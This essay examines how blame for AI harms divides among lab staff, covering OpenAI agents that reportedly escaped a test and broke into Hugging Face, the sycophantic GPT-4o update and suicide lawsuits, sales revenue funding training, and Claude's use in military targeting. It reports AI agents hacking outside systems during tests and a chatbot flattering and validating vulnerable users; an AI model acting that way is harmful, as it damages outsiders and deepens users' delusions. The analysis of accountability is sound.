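Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. On his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

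Suppose that monitoring the test would have cost $50,000 and reliably prevented a break-in that would cost other people $5 million. If the chance of a break-in looked like 0.5% in early May, the expected loss was $25,000, less than the cost of monitoring, so leaving the monitors off was not negligent. If the warnings had raised that chance to 5% by July, the expected loss was $250,000 and the same choice had become negligent. These figures are invented, but they show how warnings can change whether an omission is negligent. The formula also favors OpenAI, since it counts a dollar the company saves as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger who never agreed to the risk.

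Complicity requires a wrong that someone else commits. If the wrong is the break-in, it is hard to say whom OpenAI's staff were complicit with, because no person set out to attack Hugging Face. The staff are more like the keepers of a dangerous animal that got loose than like a burglar's helpers.

"Complicity" fits better if the principal wrong is running a dangerous test without proper precautions. The managers who approved this would be committing that wrong rather than contributing to it. An employee who started the test, knowing that agents had got online before and that nobody was monitoring their reasoning, would be complicit even if they did their own job carefully. Someone on call who carelessly but honestly misread an alert might be negligent but not complicit, because they did not knowingly help others do wrong.

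On the evidence so far, most of what went wrong at OpenAI looks like negligence. That judgment could change if internal records show that many people understood the danger and carried on. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so staff at any frontier lab who now run such a test unmonitored will find it harder to claim they didn't know what could happen.

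### The lawsuit and the European inquiries

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the break-in (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", meaning they either knew or deliberately avoided knowing. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

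OpenAI's published account supports a charge of carelessness better than either of these. One team knew about the agents' internet access in May, others dealt with the alert in June, and the leaders responsible in July did not connect these facts. The company had the information, but perhaps no single employee had enough of it to know what was coming. That would lessen the blame on each of them, except the managers whose job was to make sure such information reached the right people.

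The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyber attacks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A lawyer told The Next Web that giving misleading answers or refusing to reply can itself lead to a fine.

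In early December the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

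Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' argument is stronger for OpenAI's research model, which was never going on sale, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, two days before the main break-in. The exemption is sensible, because scientists could do little if every experiment had to meet the standards for a finished product. But on a broad reading, a lab would face the fewest rules when testing a model that it considered too dangerous to sell, with its safeguards reduced, even though tests can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's harmed Hugging Face.

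## Product and growth staff: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Product staff make decisions that are meant to reach the public, whereas OpenAI's hacking test reached outsiders only because its isolation failed. Within a day, a release can change what hundreds of millions of people read. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval at the expense of what is true or good for them.

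Most users found the flattery merely annoying. Critics allege that OpenAI wronged vulnerable people by exposing them to a chatbot that it knew, or should have known, could deepen their delusions, dependence or despair.

### From release to withdrawal

The first warning came in March, when Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

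Engineers prepared an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They made many versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on a small number of users. The version they chose, known inside the company as HH, began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. ChatGPT told one user, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business idea.

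By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI went back only as far as GG because an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left much of the problem in place.

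### How a thumbs-up changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings entered the training. After pretraining, a model is trained on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether people like it.

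The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

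A small shift in weight can be enough to do this. Imagine a candid reply that scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.3 with users, and a flattering one that scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

candid reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

With these invented scores, the flattering reply scores higher once w, the weight on user ratings, is above one third. Training therefore rewards candour at a weight of 30% and flattery at 35%. The engineers who adjust the weight may not intend to make the model flatter users.

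### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's automated tests of HH generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who were given HH with those of other users. People preferred HH's responses and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily.

The doubts came from people who had talked to the model at length in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

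Accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling a specific diagnosis, so how much blame the people who approved the release deserve depends partly on what they had read.

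OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The company therefore had to decide whether to rely on good metrics or its testers' impressions. It relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI has not said who gave the final approval.

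The numbers were also a poor guide to rare harms. If an update caused a crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 people would have about a 61% chance of including no such case. The same update would cause 50,000 crises among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. A bigger trial would not have solved the problem, because a person who returns every night while suffering from a delusion looks the same in the data as a satisfied customer.

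### Growth targets and earlier warnings

Turley had worked at the consumer companies Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022. In early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley said was controversial among researchers who did not see why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, saying that people return to a product they find useful.

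Some OpenAI staff had seen the risk years earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the *Times* that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 the company Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer artificial companions, and many of its customers fell in love with them. Krueger tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

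In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and challenged delusions more. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

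A company can reach such a goal by making its product more useful, and the *Times* did not report that anyone proposed to reach it by making ChatGPT flatter people again. But OpenAI set the goal after learning that a more agreeable chatbot brings people back and can hurt some of them. Whoever sets a growth target with that knowledge has to attach a limit to it, such as a cap on how often users show signs of dependence. Otherwise staff have a measurable target that favors making the chatbot more agreeable, with only a general principle against doing so.

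### Raine v. OpenAI and the later lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT for schoolwork and then began to confide in it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents his parents. This was two weeks before the update, which therefore cannot have contributed to his death. The family's suit, filed in August 2025, concerns GPT-4o's design more generally. His parents allege that the chatbot made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific information about methods.

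According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm (Fortune, 2025). The difference in mentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply that urges someone to ring a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The flags are more damaging. The *Times* reported that OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of self-harm, so software may have labelled the messages without anyone acting on the labels.

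OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

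The history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to what caused the death. The terms of use are a much weaker defence, since a company can expect a teenager in despair to ignore them. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, the kind that dependent users have.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and others over delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that they allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In February 2026 a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped twelve cases together (*Order re*, 2026), which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order lists OpenAI's companies and Altman as defendants, but no product manager or tester.

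By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died a year after the April update, so the allegations now extend well beyond that release. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas people suing over a service usually have to prove carelessness.

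Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company sought to manipulate users and build dependence. This accusation is more serious than carelessness, but OpenAI's accounts of the April update support carelessness better. A company that wanted dependent users would have had little reason to withdraw HH so quickly, although the public ridicule gave it one.

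### What flattery does to people

Experiments support part of the case against models that flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

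Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political views in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and participants thought the chatbot was unbiased. Both studies measured attitudes after brief exposure. Neither shows that flattery causes psychosis or suicide, which would be unethical to test experimentally.

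Evidence from ordinary use is closer to the decision OpenAI's staff faced. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model was distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion. A lab that trains on thumbs-up data may therefore reward some of the replies it should most want to prevent.

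OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The finding should still have worried anyone whose job was to increase use.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%, or 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. These figures indicate how many people a change in the chatbot's manner could help or hurt, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one in twenty American adults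 report in government surveys that they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users.

### Four jobs in one release

Product work is closer to identifiable victims than most other work at a lab. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal's choice comes between the lab and the harm, but in these lawsuits there is often no other wrongdoer. The family can point to the words ChatGPT wrote to their child, and product staff shaped the tone of those words. The user makes choices too, but a chatbot that encourages a delusion weakens the judgment the user needs in order to stop.

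The person who approved HH had the most direct control, since the update could not go out without approval. That person had seen good numbers and heard an uncertain warning, and the company could reverse the release in a day, so the release itself was a fairly ordinary mistake. Leaving GG in place until August is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew that GG was sycophantic and reports of users in crisis were accumulating.

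Software is easy to reverse, which makes an approver's decision easier to defend if they watch for harm and harder to defend if they don't. Staff who could withdraw a version and don't are deciding again each week to keep it. Fixing problems after release is adequate for bad jokes but not for suicidal users, who may die before staff withdraw the version.

Whoever set the engagement target was further from any one conversation, because engineers had to find ways to meet it and someone else had to approve the result. But a target influences every release. A manager who began counting return visits in 2023 had little reason to think the measure would reward harm, but had plenty of reason to think so after the MIT study, the March emails and the April update.

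The analyst who ran the A/B test reported what users preferred. Reporting this truthfully is not wrong, and an analyst is easy to replace. But few people were in a better position to know what the test could not detect, and an analyst who let evidence that users liked the update pass as evidence that it was good for them would deserve some blame for the decision that followed.

The tester who objected has the best defence of the four. OpenAI has since said that testers' impressions can block a release even when the numbers look good, so the objection had some effect, though too late for HH. But the Model Behavior team had spent years turning ChatGPT from a stiff assistant into a warm, empathetic friend, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuits treat that warmth as part of the defect. A tester who helped create the warmth and opposed its excess is blameless for the April release but may share responsibility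 for the design.

These staff can be complicit without wanting anyone harmed, though they are less to blame, as Lepora and Goodin's example of a doctor who wrote a prescription for money shows. Cigarette marketers also wanted to gain customers, not to cause cancer. It is harder to tell whether staff wanted users to become dependent. If people return because ChatGPT solves their problems, dependence in a few of them is a side effect. But if a team learns that its growth comes from lonely people who cannot stop talking to ChatGPT, and welcomes that growth, it is relying on their dependence to meet its target. The test is whether the team would accept a change that reduced both dependence and use.

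### Choice, benefit and cause

The defence that adults choose to use ChatGPT and can stop has some force for an adult who deliberately selects a friendlier personality, which ChatGPT now allows. But users did not choose HH, which replaced the version they had been using. OpenAI admits that it did not announce the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Choice is also a weak defence when the user is 16, and it is no defence for harm to people who never took part in the conversation. In one pair of cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, who had not agreed to the risk, and to his own suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the case over his suicide to proceed, according to Daily Journal (2026).

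A better defence is that ChatGPT helps a great many people, some of whom have nobody else to talk to late at night. This is a good reason to offer a chatbot, but releasing HH could only be justified by the benefits HH added, and its flattery added little that anyone needed. GG is a more difficult case, because removing it would also have taken away its improvements in science and coding. OpenAI could perhaps have kept those improvements and trained the flattery out, but that takes time, and until then it had to choose between a more capable model and a safer one.

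The last defence, that nobody can show what caused a particular death, is serious in court. Suppose that in a group of a million people, 10 would die by suicide in a year anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 12. Two of the 12 deaths are due to the chatbot, but each family can show only a one in six chance that theirs was among them. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so on statistics alone the company would win all 12 cases.

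Unlike smokers' families, these families have chat records that show what the product contributed on each day. Those records can support both sides. In the Raine case, the same chat history contains more than 100 referrals to help and, allegedly, information about methods.

The defence is weaker outside court, where blame depends on what product staff could have expected. Someone who knowingly exposed a million vulnerable people to an avoidable risk is to blame for doing so even if no family can prove its case. By the same standard, staff who took reasonable care would not be to blame just because a user later died.

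## Sales staff and the revenue that pays for training

A lab's sales staff face the accusation that they contribute to the reckless building of ever more powerful AI, because customers' money helps to train the next model. This accusation holds even if every customer uses the current model harmlessly. Harm that a particular customer does with the model is a separate matter, as is the harm to particular people alleged by the families suing OpenAI over its product.

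Anthropic is the best case to study because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the American public. It filed a detailed description of its business with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, added its third-quarter results on 2 November and sold the shares later that month.

### Where customers' money goes

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table combines figures from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

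| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 58% |

As the operating loss might suggest, training in 2025 was largely paid for by investors rather than customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue that year, and spent about $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers and $4.1 billion on training. The $1.8 billion left after serving customers could have paid for at most 44% of the training.

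By 2026, sales revenue could cover the full cost of training. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of computing, which left more than $13 billion of revenue for everything else. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

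Research and development covers more than training runs. Epoch AI looked at three AI companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai in China, and found that final training runs used a minority of their research computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments. This does little to weaken the accusation, because labs run experiments partly to learn how to train stronger models, though some of the experiments are about safety.

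### From a sale to a training run

Suppose a salesperson signs up an insurance company that spends $20 million on Claude in the third quarter. The sale can help pay for training in three ways.

The most obvious way a sale supports training is by bringing in cash. On the first-half figures, serving the insurer costs less than $4 million in computing, which leaves more than $16 million. At $2 per chip-hour (an invented price), $16 million would buy Anthropic 8 million chip-hours of training. The engineer who shortened a 100-day run by five days saved less than a third as many, though that improvement also helps later runs. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it would not cancel a training run for lack of $16 million.

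The sale to the insurer also raises Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters from 46.6% to 46.7%. Investors who had seen such figures bought a record $81.3 billion of the company's shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Finally, sales growth helps justify the next computing contract. Anthropic rents most of its computers, so others must borrow the money to build them. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that builders can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. In one deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults,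 so it is also relying on Anthropic's future sales. Epoch AI concludes that investors will lend against a lab's promises if suppliers take on part of the risk.

The link from growth to new contracts is the strongest of the three. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that about $448 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, customers would pay Anthropic only about $288 billion by then. Its cash and credit in September, plus the money from the share sale, total about $228 billion, a quarter of all the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, or from investors and lenders who expect customers to come. Kai Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*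 that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this spending.

After the salesperson closes the deal, executives still have to sign a contract, lenders have to approve it, a builder has to install the chips, and the lab has to decide what to train on them. On Lepora and Goodin's account, each of these choices reduces the salesperson's responsibility. The sale is also easier to reverse than the commitments it supports. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, whereas some of Anthropic's electricity contracts run for 20 years.

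### Dividing the blame for $20 million

Anthropic's exact revenue for the quarter was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The salesperson's share is therefore:

20 ÷ 16,956 = 0.12%

How much blame the salesperson bears depends on how it is divided among contributors. The table compares the salesperson with a colleague who sold a tenth as much. The last row uses a hypothetical case in which Anthropic orders another $500 million of computing each time its quarterly revenue rises by a further $500 million.

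| Rule | Sold $20 million | Sold $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Blame in proportion to share of revenue | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| Every knowing participant bears it in full | 100% | 100% |
| Only contributions that proved decisive count | Almost certainly nothing | Almost certainly nothing |
| Chance of being decisive, judged in advance | 4% | 0.4% |

Dividing blame by share of revenue distinguishes large contributions from small ones, but it has the strange result that blame for the same sale shrinks as the company grows. The same $20 million would have been 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue a year earlier, so the salesperson's blame would have fallen to a twelfth of what it was, although the models that the money pays for have become more powerful. A tiny percentage is also no excuse when the wrong is very large, for the same reason that a single day's delay can matter.

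Holding everyone fully to blame avoids both problems, but it makes the two salespeople equally culpable, and a receptionist who understands the business as culpable as the chief executive. Lepora and Goodin reserve full responsibility for co-principals. A head of sales who helps plan how much revenue the next cluster requires may be a co-principal, while someone who sells to insurers under that plan is more plausibly a contributor.

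If only decisive contributions count, nearly every salesperson is innocent, because Anthropic would have trained the same models without that person. But about 850 people who each sold $20 million would together have brought in the whole quarter's revenue, and all of them would be innocent under this rule, as the five dispatchers were.

The rule works better if it includes the chance that a sale is decisive. A $20 million sale has a 4% chance of taking revenue past the next $500 million mark and triggering an order for $500 million of computing. On average, it therefore adds $20 million of computing. Real managers do not order computing this neatly, and may overlook small differences in revenue. Even so, a sale that will probably change nothing can add, on average, about its own value in computing.

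A salesperson's share of revenue is a reasonable guide to how much they contributed compared with other salespeople, but not to how much blame they deserve, because contribution is only one factor in Lepora and Goodin's formula. Someone who sold $2 million after concluding that the company was reckless may be more to blame than someone who sold $20 million after seriously investigating the company and concluding that it was careful.

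The 0.12% figure is probably too high even as a measure of contribution, because the insurer might have bought Claude without the salesperson's help. If there was a 70% chance of that, the salesperson's expected contribution was $6 million, or 0.04% of revenue. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that growth came from good work by the people who look after those customers, but much of it must be due to the engineers and researchers who made the model more useful.

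A sale won from another lab also adds less to the race than a sale to a company new to AI. If the insurer had been about to choose OpenAI, the salesperson only redirected $20 million that would have gone to OpenAI.

### Whether sales really fund training

Because money can be moved between uses, a sale can help fund training even if its revenue is spent on something else. A salesperson might object that the insurer's $20 million perhaps went on salaries, but that would free other money for training. Similarly, a father who pays his adult son's rent, knowing that the son will gamble away whatever he saves, has paid for the gambling even though none of the father's own money reaches the casino. How much a sale contributes to training depends on what the company would have cut without it. For a company as rich as Anthropic, that may be nothing this year and a little of the next computing contract.

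Investors might also fill the gap if sales fell short. They did so in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's computing cost twice its revenue, and they could easily replace the $20 million now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. As far as cash is concerned, this is a good defence for one salesperson. But investors cannot replace sales in general, because they invest in the expectation of sales and would have much less reason to continue if customers stopped buying.

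Few people blame taxpayers for funding an unjust war as much as they blame the generals. Sales staff fund training in a similar way, but they have more choice about it than taxpayers do. The law forces people to pay tax, and an individual taxpayer has almost no influence over how the government spends it. Sales staff choose their job, and many of them could sell something else.

Customers are a harder comparison, because they also choose to pay. The insurer, not the salesperson, provides the $20 million, so its contribution to Anthropic's revenue is more central. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and any of them could reduce that revenue more by leaving than most salespeople could by resigning. A company that spends this much should find out what its supplier is doing.

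The salesperson's job, though, is to make Anthropic's revenue grow, and when one customer leaves, the salesperson looks for another. The insurer wants to process claims, and would be just as happy if Anthropic never trained another model. Sales staff therefore share the company's aim of growth, even if they have no wish to build superintelligence. They also work inside the company and can more easily learn how it spends the money. So an insurer that spends $20 million may contribute more than the person who sold to it and still be less to blame.

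A salesperson can also reply that revenue pays for safety research. This is true, but the strength of the defence depends on how the lab divides the money. Suppose 10% of each extra dollar goes to safety and 50% to making models more powerful. A dollar of safety work then has to remove at least five times as much risk as a dollar of the other work adds, or the extra revenue will add more risk than it removes. The salesperson doesn't choose the real proportions, but should at least ask what they are before relying on this defence.

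### Selling for the more careful lab

The most ambitious defence of sales work extends Carlsmith's case for Anthropic. Commercial success pays for the research and influence he values, and it lets a careful lab shape the industry because competitors copy successful companies. If a careless lab earned the money instead, the industry would follow a worse example.

There is some evidence for this. Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators more access in September, though OpenAI may have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in more than to Anthropic's example. Anthropic's legal structure also gives it some protection from shareholders who want faster growth. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose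 members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors.

But success also creates pressure to go faster. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to sound ordinary, so the filing may understate how cautious its leaders are. Its spending commitments are better evidence of this pressure, because Anthropic has to honour them whatever its leaders believe. Mowshowitz blames part of the third-quarter slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. If he is right, Anthropic can't keep its customers for long without training stronger models,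 and it needs far more revenue from them to pay for the computers it has already ordered.

A month after the filing, Anthropic did slow down on its own by postponing its next pretraining run. A company short of money would have found this harder, so commercial success can give a lab some freedom to wait, though Anthropic has used that freedom only for a short delay. The evidence so far suggests that a rich, careful lab will adopt safety measures that require little sacrifice, but has only begun to accept ones that could lose it customers.

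Sales staff have some influence over how much it costs the company to delay a model. A salesperson who wins a contract by promising a stronger model by spring gives the company another reason not to delay it. Someone who sells for Anthropic because they think it is careful could tell customers that the next model will be delayed if it is not safe, and accept losing some of them to a lab that promises a date.

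## Sales to the military: Claude in the Maven system

An insurance company that buys Claude helps pay for the next model and probably hurts nobody with the current one, but a military customer may use the current one to help decide what to bomb. Sales staff can then be accused of supplying a tool for the buyer's wrongdoing, as gas suppliers convicted after wars did.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed a girls' school in Minab. The US military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, which reportedly ran Claude at the time.

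### Who sold what to whom

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that recognises objects in drone footage. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data analysis company Palantir. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets.

Anthropic reached the military mainly through Palantir. In November 2024, the two companies and Amazon's cloud business agreed to offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies inside Palantir's software, on secret networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon also gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

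The full contracts are not public. In 2024 Anthropic said it would let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but would keep its bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance. By early 2026 it was insisting on two narrower limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Neither prohibits an officer from using Claude to prepare a strike that a person then approves.

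### The dispute of 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. Dario Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

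On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night, and the war began the next day. Anthropic sued in March. A judge in California blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

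The dispute shows that a negotiator can hold to a limit, though with serious consequences, and that competitors may then take the business. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a US government legal brief revealed the Pentagon was also using xAI's model Grok in Maven against Iran. Claude was therefore probably not essential to the system.

Anthropic also told the California court that it could not see what Claude was doing inside the government's closed networks or switch it off. A lab therefore has about as little control over its model on a closed network as Tesch's firm had over gas it had delivered, so any protection the lab wants has to be in the contract.

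### What happened in Minab

The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other counts differ, including a higher one from Iranian state media. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated them since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.

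The evidence that the United States fired the missile is very strong, although the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. The weapon was a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war uses. People briefed on a preliminary military investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target.

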